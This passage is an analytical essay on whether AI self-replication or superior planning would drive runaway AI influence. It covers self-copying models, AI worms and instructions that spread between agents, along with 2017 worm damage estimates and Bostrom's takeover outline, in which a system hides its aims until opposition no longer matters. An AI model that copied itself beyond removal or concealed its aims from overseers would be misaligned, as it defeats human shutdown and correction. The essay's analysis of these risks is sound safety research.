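# Replication versus cognition as the driver of runaway AI influence

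## Two accounts of how an AI system could gain runaway influence

Runaway AI influence is a hypothetical process in which an AI system's hold over machines, money or human decisions grows faster than people can restrain it, with each gain making the next one easier. Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about what would drive it. Some point to replication, in which a system copies itself onto more computers than anyone could remove it from, while others point to cognition, in which a single system plans better than the people and institutions around it. Two hypothetical cases illustrate the difference.

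In one scenario, a modest model that anyone can download writes code and emails about as well as a competent junior employee. A copy starts running on a computer whose owner never installed it, and that copy starts others. A few months later, copies are running on a hundred thousand machines in offices, homes and rented data centres. No single copy does anything clever, but together they have a great deal of computing power and can send more messages than a large company. Whenever an administrator wipes one machine, a copy elsewhere takes over another.

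A brilliant model could also gain influence without copying itself or leaving its developer's servers, even if an engineer could switch it off at any time. Suppose its advice on which research to fund has been right so often that the company's managers no longer seek a second opinion. They let it draft contracts, then replies to regulators, then the plan for training its own successor. Some large customers and a couple of government ministries do the same. After two years, many important decisions follow plans that no one at the company could have drawn up, and no one there can tell whether those plans still serve the company.

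In both accounts, influence means the ability to change what happens outside the system, such as which programs run on which computers, where money goes, and what people believe and decide. Influence becomes runaway when its growth causes further growth and people cannot respond fast enough. Ordinary software can have a lot of influence that isn't runaway. A navigation app directs millions of drivers every morning, but its makers can change the routes the next day, and directing traffic doesn't make the app harder to correct.

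Runaway influence requires a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs return to it as inputs. The modest model spreads by copying itself, and each copy occupies a computer from which it can make more. The total rises as long as a copy makes, on average, more than one new working copy before someone removes it. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. The brilliant model gains trust and access by giving good advice. As people involve it in more decisions and give it more information and resources, its advice becomes better and harder to do without. Research may add another loop if the model helps to build a successor that plans better still. The end point of this path is what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that no opponent could undo.

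Shutdown also fails for different reasons in the two cases. Nobody can switch off all hundred thousand machines running the copies, whereas the developer's staff could switch off its servers but see no reason to.

Either case could end in loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Runaway influence can lead to loss of control, but people might still halt it before then.

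### Models, weights and copies

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. In a language model, both are mostly text. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. For most practical purposes the weights are the model, because whoever has them can run it.

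The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can refuse a request, cut off a customer or shut down the service. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that also requires the developer to provide a full description of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. Under either definition, the release is permanent because the developer cannot recall files that others have saved.

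A model by itself only responds to input. Programmers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and running it in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, pursuing a goal with little or no human oversight. The software that runs this loop is called scaffolding. Copying an agent therefore means moving both the scaffolding and the model's weights, and then getting them to run.

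Replication means making another working copy of an AI system on a different machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) require the copy to run separately, have the same functions as the original, and keep going if the original stops. This rules out a system built on a closed model, unless the model's weights leave the developer's control. The system's scaffolding might move to a new computer, but the copy would still depend on the developer's servers for every decision, and both the original and the copy would stop if the developer shut those servers down. A more demanding notion is autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to copy oneself, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles without human help.

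A copy also needs computing power, though much less than its maker needed. Training a large model can occupy a data centre for months, but a copy starts with the finished weights and only has to run them. That takes a machine with enough fast memory to hold the weights. A model with 14 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 28 gigabytes, which is within reach of a good personal computer. Pan and colleagues observed successful self-replication in models of that size. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, so far fewer machines could host a copy.

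Small models can still be capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

### Threat models and tests

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. The two opening cases are rough threat models, and a serious version would spell out each step so that someone could check whether it is possible. Much of that checking relies on capability evaluations, which test what a system can do when it tries.

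A system's capability to do something differs from its propensity, meaning its tendency to do it without being told to. If a researcher instructs an agent to copy itself and it succeeds, the agent has shown a capability. The test gives little information about the agent's propensity to copy itself, for example halfway through an unrelated bookkeeping job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats capability and propensity as separate parts of assessing loss of control, with the study of propensity covering how often and why systems use capabilities that undermine control.

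Evaluators also have to rely on proxies, which are things they can measure that tend to go with what they care about. No responsible laboratory will release an agent onto the internet to see how far it spreads, or put a model in charge of a government ministry to see whether it takes over. Researchers instead build a small closed network or set a long programming task, and infer the danger from the result. That inference can fail if the test measures something else, such as the model's memory of a similar puzzle in its training data, or if the setting is so artificial that the result does not carry over to the world.

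In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) looked for both failures in 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. No study scored high on how well its findings would generalise to real deployment. They suspect that no responsibly run study of the most dangerous properties can score high, which would leave a permanent gap between what researchers can test and what they fear. They also graded autonomous replication, persuasion and strategic deception each on its own evidence. This is a sensible approach for comparing the two accounts, since a model might be good at copying itself and bad at persuading people, or the reverse.

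### Where the two ideas came from

Both ideas predate the AI systems that now worry people. In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a series of lectures at the University of Illinois, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He began by noting that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as they are, and over evolutionary time their descendants can become more complicated.

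His solution combined three devices, none of which can reproduce alone. Device A builds any machine from a written description of it. Device B copies descriptions. Device C is a controller that has B duplicate the description, has A build the machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the result. If the whole assembly receives a description of A, B and C together, it builds another A, B and C with a description attached, and the new assembly can do the same. If the description also includes some further device D, every descendant carries D as well, and an accidental change in the description of D passes to later generations.

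Von Neumann's theory covered both copying and improvement, although he is usually treated as the forerunner of the copying account. He thought that machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, but that above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Later writers separated the two ideas.

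Programs that moved between computers came two decades later. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that travelled across the Arpanet (the forerunner of the internet) one machine at a time. Ray Tomlinson then made a version that left copies behind, and a companion program called Reaper found and deleted them. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, took the name "worm" from a science-fiction novel. They used worms at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to put idle computers to work at night. Their worms never broke into anything, since a machine had to accept a request before it would load one. Even so, they left a small worm running one evening and came back in the morning to find dozens of crashed computers, some behind locked doors. They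 stopped every copy with an emergency signal they had built in, but counted 100 crashed machines around the building. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted on its way between computers.

The Morris worm was released in November 1988 without permission and had no built-in stop signal. *The Morris Worm*, an FBI history of the episode, estimates that it hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. It had virtually no intelligence. Worms of this kind follow fixed instructions, so they can't spread any further once engineers repair the flaw they exploit. An AI worm uses a language model to decide what to do on each machine it reaches, so no single repair is sure to stop it.

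The classic statement of the thinking account is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't require the machine to exist in more than one place. Most of the later dispute concerns the last step, which requires each generation to improve on the one before by enough to keep the process going. The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", though Good added the condition that the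 machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

### Why the difference matters in practice

Someone who worries about copying will test whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself, pay for the computing it uses and recover when something breaks. If the worry is planning, the tests will cover long projects, research ability and persuasion, where success is harder to define and evaluators have to rely much more on proxies. A developer with money for only one set of tests has to choose between them. A government faces the same choice when it writes into law a threshold, which is a capability level at which a law or a company's safety policy requires further measures.

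The two accounts also differ on which models to watch. If copying is the danger, they are the models that can run on ordinary hardware without their maker's help, which are mostly small and open. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues complain that public debate has focused on the largest models and dismissed the small, free ones as too weak to matter. Their prototype AI worm, which they confined to an isolated test network, ran on an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor. If the danger is instead planning, the most capable models need watching, and for now those are large and closed.

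That division is rough. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average, so a closed model that is a formidable planner today may have an openly downloadable equal before the end of the year. Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights. An open-weight model can become more dangerous after its release, because other people can train it further. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging such a model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it, and warns that a capability safely below a threshold in a closed model may cross it in an open one.

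The two accounts also differ in who could intervene. A closed model's developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and limit how much any customer uses. Guan and colleagues point out that none of these measures work on a model running on someone else's computer. The developer of an open-weight model can still decide to keep the weights before release. After release, the people who own the machines, run the networks or rent out computing power have to find copies faster than new ones appear. They could do nothing about the brilliant model in the second account, because it breaks into no computers and sends no suspicious traffic. Only the organisations that take its advice could stop it, by limiting what it can see and do, checking its plans, and staying able to manage without it.

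## How copying could drive influence, and what limits it

Whether people can remove copies faster than new ones appear depends partly on what is spreading. Researchers use "replication" for four different processes, which differ in who, if anyone, could stop them.

### Four processes that share a name

In the most literal sense, a model replicates by copying its weights to another machine, where the copy no longer depends on the original. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once agents spread this way "there is no single off switch", because a growing number of them are running in many places. Someone might release such an agent on purpose, as criminals already release ordinary worms, or an agent might start copying itself on its own initiative. Keeping capable models away from criminals would help only against deliberate release, but removing the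 copies once they are running is much the same job in either case.

A worm can also use a model that runs somewhere else. The part that spreads is then an ordinary program that takes its instructions from the model. If the model runs on a commercial developer's servers, the developer can stop every copy of the worm by closing one account. That isn't possible if the worm uses an open-weight model running on machines it has already taken over. Guan and colleagues, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), write of their prototype that "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread".

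Instructions can also spread between agents, because many agents read messages and files that other agents have written. If a message gets each agent that reads it to pass it on, it spreads without any program or model moving to a new machine. *AgentWorm* (2026) and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) both study this spread as an epidemic. The agents still belong to companies and individuals who can reset them or turn them off, so an outbreak lasts only as long as those owners fail to notice it or act together. It could do a lot of damage in that time, because the agents may already have access to their owners' accounts and files.

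By far the most common kind of copying is lawful. Developers and their customers run many copies of the same model, and commercial services start more when demand rises. Each copy has an owner who pays for it, knows where it is and can stop it, so these copies aren't evidence of runaway replication. They matter more to the planning account, in which people could stop a model but no longer want to.

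That leaves two kinds of system that could keep running even if all the machines' owners objected. One is a model that copies its own weights to new machines, and the other is a worm whose model runs on computers the worm has taken over.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose that each copy makes b new working copies a week on average, and that people remove copies at a rate of d per existing copy per week. If N₀ copies exist at the start, the number after t weeks is

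N(t) = N₀ exp((b − d)t)

where exp is the exponential function. The population grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if it is smaller. An average copy lasts 1/d weeks and makes b new copies in each of them, so the reproduction number R is b/d. A growing population doubles every ln 2/(b − d) weeks, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. Each case starts with 100 copies, and each copy makes one new copy every two weeks. Only the removal rate differs between cases.

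| b | d | R | Change in population | Copies after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | Doubles every 2.3 weeks | About 244,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | Doubles every 6.9 weeks | About 1,350 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | Halves every 6.9 weeks | About 7 |

With d at 0.6, the average copy still survives for 12 days, but copies disappear a little faster than they reproduce. Defenders therefore win without ever having to find every copy in a single week. The outcome depends on whether b stays above d after people start to respond, so a large total, such as the hundred thousand machines in the opening scenario, doesn't by itself show that people have lost.

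R alone doesn't show how much time defenders have. If b were 5 and d were 2, R would still be 2.5, but the population would double every 39 hours instead of every 16 days. Defenders need time to notice an outbreak, identify it and agree on a response, and until then d is close to zero. A fast worm can do most of its spreading in that time.

*AgentWorm* shows how much a published R depends on assumptions. It multiplies the share of attempts that succeeded, between 40 and 84 per cent depending on the model, by an assumed five contacts per cycle of interaction, to get an R of 2.0 to 4.2. That R covers only one cycle, but an agent may stay infected for many. If operators reset 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, the paper's R over a whole infection is 21 to 32. By its formula, operators would have to reset about two-thirds of infected agents every cycle to end an outbreak, even among agents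 that use the most resistant model. The success rates come from experiments, but the five contacts and the 5 per cent reset rate are assumptions, and real organisations could differ widely on both.

An average rate of spread also hides differences between copies. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a few agents did most of the spreading while many infected no others, a pattern epidemiologists call superspreading. Superspreading makes small outbreaks more likely to die out by chance. It also makes removing the most active spreaders, if defenders can identify them, far more effective than removing copies at random.

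### The supply of suitable machines

Exponential growth stops when copies run short of places to go. Let K be the number of machines that could host a copy. If copies find new hosts at random, some of the machines they find will already have one, and the rate of successful copying falls from b to b(1 − N/K). Growth ends when this equals d, which happens at

N = K(1 − d/b) = K(1 − 1/R)

With b at 0.5, d at 0.2 and 50,000 suitable machines (again invented numbers), the population levels off at 30,000. *AgentWorm* uses a formula of the same form and predicts that about 95 per cent of agents would be infected at any time, even with the most resistant model and occasional resets.

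This steady level depends on copies being able to return to a machine after someone has cleaned it. If the owner also repairs the flaw that let the copy in, the machine permanently leaves the pool. K then shrinks week by week, and the population can fall to nothing even if no one gets better at finding copies. Running out of fresh hosts has a similar effect. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R fell below 1 as the uninfected agents ran out, and total infections grew roughly linearly.

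K is very different for an ordinary worm and for a model that carries its weights. An ordinary worm can use almost any machine with the right flaw. A model also needs a machine powerful enough to run it and a way to deliver the weights. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. At 100 megabits per second, sending 400 gigabytes takes almost nine hours. Sending the 28 gigabytes of a 14-billion-weight model takes about 37 minutes, still far longer than sending the few megabytes of a typical worm. One of the experts, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, couldn't feasibly replicate at present because it needs too many resources.

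A small model can run on far more devices than a large one but is worse at breaking into them. *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 study of this trade-off. The researchers ran one of Google's small Gemma models across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, showing that weak devices can do together what none of them could do alone. They also tested whether AI agents could find another device, gain access to it, set up a model there and continue from the new host. No model they tested was both capable enough to complete that sequence and small enough to run on those devices.

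The tests made access easy by using simulated devices that lacked the protection of a properly secured device. Anthropic nevertheless projects that small models could be capable enough by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, large transfers and constant communication between devices would be conspicuous, and cheap processors would be slow. Splitting a model across devices also reduces the number of copies. If every copy needs 15 boxes, a million captured boxes can run fewer than 67,000 copies.

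### What a copy has to do

A million idle copies change little beyond using electricity, slowing down their hosts and making work for technicians. The Conficker worm of 2008 was close to being idle in this way. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), it reached about 10 million machines, but the criminals who controlled it never used it for a significant attack. It had spread so widely that security experts around the world were watching it, and the criminals feared prosecution.

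For spread to become influence, copies have to reach something that matters outside the computer, such as money, private information or people who will act on a message. They have to use it competently, and their actions have to work together. Ten thousand copies that send contradictory instructions to the same bank may achieve less than a single copy that sends a convincing instruction. Copies also have to survive being noticed. Acting tends to raise d in the formula, because a copy that empties an account is much easier to notice than one that does nothing.

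Criminals already solve most of these problems without AI. Arntz gives the example of Mirai, malicious software that recruited routers and security cameras into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Its operators used the devices to overwhelm websites with traffic. BADBOX 2.0 made money more quietly by routing other people's internet traffic through hijacked consumer devices. In both cases the devices could be simple because people chose the targets and handled the money. If an AI system spread with no human operator, its copies would have to do that work themselves. People disagree about whether the copies would also have to earn enough to pay for their computing.

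Runaway influence also requires that what the copies gain helps them make more copies or protect the ones they have. Stolen money could do this if it paid for more computing. Destruction alone usually doesn't, and the two most costly worms on record were almost entirely destructive.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers around the world and demanding a ransom to unlock them. In about seven hours it infected roughly 230,000 machines, including many in England's National Health Service. Infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours, so a defence that took weeks to work would have been useless.

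The WannaCry worm stopped doing most of its damage because of an oddity in its code. Before encrypting a machine's files, it checked whether a gibberish web address led to a live page, and if the page was live, it left the files alone. After a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed the address and registered it for a small fee, new encryption nearly stopped and the spread slowed sharply. Hutchins has suggested that the attackers, who worked for North Korea, released WannaCry by accident before it was ready.

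Russian state hackers launched NotPetya on 27 June of the same year. It also displayed a ransom demand, probably as a disguise, since victims had no way to recover their data. NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines, three-quarters of them in Ukraine. This is a rough figure, which Halstead and Righetti derive from one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. The attackers had designed the worm to spread within an organisation's network but not between networks. That kept most of the damage in Ukraine, though the worm also reached foreign companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived.

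Hutchins could disable WannaCry everywhere at once because every copy contained the same check, and NotPetya had few ways to spread outside the networks where it started. A worm without those limits would have been much harder to contain, since people did not stop either of these by cleaning machines faster than they were infected. The copies of an AI worm might also share a weakness, because they would all run the same model, but defenders could not count on finding it within seven hours.

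In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group, Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. For NotPetya they rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight large victims. Crosignani and colleagues also compared companies that did business with the victims to similar companies that did not, and estimated that customers further down the supply chain lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. A cruder method based on a Ukrainian minister's statement gives only $2.6 billion. The WannaCry estimate is less reliable still, because Halstead and Righetti extrapolated it from the costs to English hospitals to the whole world. They consider anything from $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

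They then ask what the worms could have done without their limits. About 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could infect if their owners had not installed Microsoft's patch. If infections had kept doubling at the observed rate, the worm would have reached all of them in another 13 hours and caused almost $4 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti reject this projection because growth would have slowed as the worm ran out of new machines, giving people time to disconnect the rest. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to close.

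Their other methods give $25 billion for replacing destroyed computers and $408 billion for a worldwide NotPetya that cost every economy the share of output the minister claimed Ukraine had lost. In 2019, the insurer Lloyd's estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion for similar scenarios with tens of millions of infected machines. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $100 billion for worst-case versions of the 2017 worms, though they add that better security has since made such an outcome harder to achieve. Their estimate depends on a judgement about which flawed method to trust, but even a figure several times lower would be an enormous amount of damage for a program with no intelligence to cause.

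Yet neither worm gave its makers much lasting power. WannaCry's ransom addresses received only about $250,000, and North Korea may never have cashed it out. The country's hackers have made far more by choosing their targets, taking $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. NotPetya hurt Ukraine but also hit companies in Russia, and Halstead and Righetti suspect this is partly why Russia hasn't released a worm since. Both worms caused great harm by spreading widely, but turning access into money took planning, and a worm that infected everything it could reach was poorly suited to that.

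### The scarce skill behind a worm

Even if a worm needs no intelligence once it is running, major worms have become less common. Low-skilled hackers used to release them regularly, and 13 of the 17 attacks in a dataset covering 1998 to 2023 happened before 2005. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, took an estimated two weeks of work to make. Software companies then improved their email filters and began to distribute repairs automatically, and the dataset contains no major worm between Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017.

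Powerful attack code became more widely available in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which appeared in May and June, both used the stolen tools. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment. They call the crucial ingredient an "elite exploit", meaning attack code that gives extensive control of a machine, works on more than 10 million systems and requires no mistake by the victim. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year developing the one that both worms used. By comparison, the damaging part of such a worm now sells for about $1,000.

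On another reading of the experiment, Russia and perhaps North Korea may already have had comparable tools and kept them for espionage, where using them wouldn't expose them to the whole world. The leaked tools were about to lose their value anyway. Elite exploits would still be scarce, since even a powerful state would be reluctant to waste one on a worm.

They probably aren't the only obstacle, however. Anyone could download the NSA's tools after the leak, and many hackers might have liked to cause chaos, but no independent hacker is known to have produced a worm as damaging as WannaCry. Even the North Korean professionals behind WannaCry made numerous mistakes. This suggests that turning a good exploit into a working worm also takes skill, although most people had only a few months to try before patches made the tools much less useful.

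To estimate what AI might change, Halstead and Righetti sorted possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that a member could make a data-damaging worm by the chance that at least one member would want to release it. They combined the results into the probability of at least one attack in a year and multiplied that by the likely damage. For example, a 20 per cent chance of an attack that would cost $10 billion gives an expected cost of $2 billion.

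They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, and the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17. The table gives median answers from the second wave.

| Attacker | At least one would be willing: experts | At least one would be willing: superforecasters | Could develop an elite exploit in a year: experts | Could develop an elite exploit in a year: superforecasters |
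|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 90% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 99% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 60% | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| State team of 100 | 57% | 18% | 27% | 70% |
| State team of 1,000 | 35% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

Broadly, the attackers most likely to want a worm are the least able to make one. This pattern partly reflects group size, since one willing person among a million hobbyists is enough to push that class's likelihood of wanting a worm towards 100 per cent. The medians also come from only four experts, but the gap in ability between lone hackers and the strongest states is so large that a few more respondents would be unlikely to close it.

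Respondents then considered a scenario in which AI has removed the bottleneck. In it, a study at the end of 2025 shows that a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers can develop elite exploits within three months if they have access to the best AI, and the model is free to download and has no safeguards. The median expert put the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 at 41 per cent, about three and a half times as high as without the improvement. The median superforecaster put it at 15 per cent, a threefold increase. Expected damage from all such worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion a year among experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters. The separate calculation by class of attacker, which covers only the first major attack, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

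The starting figures look too high. Two attacks since 2009 cost about $11 billion in total, an average of less than $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the respondents' estimates of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. The proportional increases may be more informative than the dollar amounts, though the same small group supplied both. The experts were a convenience sample, some had also commented on drafts of the report, and respondents had no chance to discuss their answers. No one will be able to score most of the forecasts, because they concern a hypothetical study. The numbers can support roughly what Halstead and Righetti claim for them, which is a guide to the order of magnitude.

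The calculation by class also leaves out any benefit to defenders. Software companies can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do and repair them. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to have the advantage at first, because AI can speed up writing a repair much more easily than it can get millions of people to install it. They think a new model would raise the risk for between two weeks and three months, and that the effect after that is unclear.

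The survey's forecasts predate Claude Mythos, which may make them out of date. The median expert expected AI to remove the bottleneck in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both years for each group). Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026. Given a set of known flaws in Firefox, an earlier Anthropic model had produced working attack code twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. None of the attacks Anthropic has described fully meets the definition of an elite exploit. Even so, Halstead and Righetti call the forecasts conservative and say it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos, without safeguards, would be enough.

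The thinking needed to create worms like those of 2017 limits their spread, but it has to happen only once. NSA analysts did the hardest part years in advance, the Shadow Brokers released it publicly, and two worms used it to spread to about 900,000 machines without any copy having to solve a problem. Someone who wanted to repeat this with AI would need a capable model to write the worm, but not to run it. A laboratory that tested only whether its model could copy itself would miss this danger.

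An AI worm would instead carry some of its reasoning ability with it, and an expert named Lie told Scientific American that it could learn as it spread. Fixing one flaw might then no longer be enough to deprive it of hosts. Better judgement could also raise b, and perhaps lower d if the copies became harder to find. GovAI's estimates can't show how large those effects would be, because Halstead and Righetti excluded worms that change their own code after release.

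## How superior planning could drive influence without spreading

Better judgement would help a worm to spread, but a system with enough of it might gain influence without spreading. Superior planning means choosing and carrying out long-term plans better than the people and institutions that might resist. A chess program that beats every human isn't a superior planner in this sense, because people can switch it off without beating it at chess.

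Superior planning combines several abilities. Suppose a model advises a company and tends to recommend whatever gets the model more computing power. To get the company to build a second data centre, it must forecast how the board and the local authorities will react to different proposals. It needs strategy to order the steps and change them when one fails. It has to persuade the finance director, and it may do research that makes the building cheaper to run. If the board would refuse once it learned why the model favours the project, the model also has to conceal its aim. A system's aim here means the result its choices tend to bring about, whether or not the system has anything like a desire.

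### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known list of such abilities, which he called cognitive superpowers. The table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, notes for an online reading group on the book.

| Superpower | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
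| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering what people do, escaping their control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest |

Hacking is at least as useful for copying as for planning. Bostrom's outline of a takeover also includes concealment, which isn't on the list. In his outline, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. In time it does most of the improving and acquires whatever superpowers it lacked. It then behaves well while secretly working out a long-term plan, and acts openly only when opposition no longer matters.

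Bostrom says a system has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so outwitting the best human strategist wouldn't be enough. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

Clear historical examples are rare. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. Another participant doubted this because the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the German invasion. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to do so.

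A system could do enormous harm without an advantage of that size. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) proposes a weaker threshold, a "major strategic advantage", defined as enough capability to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Runaway influence could begin before a system reaches even this threshold.

### An argument with four premises

Sceptics complain that the case for AI catastrophe has no standard form that they could answer. Mechanize, an AI company with a stake in the outcome, makes this complaint in an essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. The planning account can at least be given a definite shape:

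1. An AI system can become much better than people at strategy.
2. It can turn better strategy into influence through access that people have already granted, such as a role in advice, research, spending or delegated decisions.
3. Its lead grows faster than rivals can catch up.
4. Its aims differ from ours, and nobody notices in time.

A system with excellent strategy and plenty of access might do no more than give very good advice. Rivals with equally good systems could counter it unless its lead kept growing. If its aims matched its owner's, any runaway influence would belong to the owner, which could still be harmful. *Could a company overpower nations* describes a company that keeps its most advanced AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the US military, but somebody would still control that AI.

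Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a strong form of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). According to a review in Lawfare, their thesis is unproven, and they don't settle how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

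### Strategy in an unpredictable world

Long plans depend on forecasts, and some things can't be forecast far ahead. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that nobody could predict the weather more than about two weeks ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If errors double every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. *Intelligence isn't always the limiting factor* (Stewart, 2026) argues that political systems, organisations and financial markets have similarly chaotic elements, which limit how far intelligence can optimise them.

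*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses games to illustrate how the value of greater intelligence depends on the task. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence would have no advantage there. Chess can be played far better than humans play it, and computers have done so since 1997. In pinball, no intelligence could plan a shot through more than a few bounces. If running a country is as unpredictable as pinball, a brilliant planner may do little better than a competent one.

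Chaos could also limit persuasion. Some brain activity appears to be chaotic, with errors growing in less than a second, so a simulation of someone's brain would soon stop matching the person. A system therefore might not be able to find a persuasive message by testing thousands of them on the simulation. AI Impacts suspects that humans are harder to manipulate than some writers assume. A system could still base its persuasion on how people usually respond, as advertisers do.

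Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term goals, where people rely on rules of thumb. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system. AI Impacts finds this unlikely because good rules of thumb are hard to work out, and the Swedish pattern could arise because leaders need charisma as well as intelligence. The data also cover only the range of human ability, which is a weak guide to the effects of greater intelligence.

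The argument from chaos has a more basic problem. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that the same reasoning would show that humans can't plan either. People manage because they correct their plans as they go and avoid situations they can't control. A skilled pinball player, for example, aims for the calmer parts of the table. One reader, in a discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, remarks that it is foolish to get into situations that demand genius when you could have avoided them.

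Chaos rules out some of the more dramatic stories, in which an AI says one odd sentence to an engineer and sets off a long chain of events that ends exactly as it intended. An AI adviser could still revise its plan every morning, using better information and making fewer mistakes than its opponents. How big an advantage that would be is unknown, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on the answer.

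### From good advice to influence

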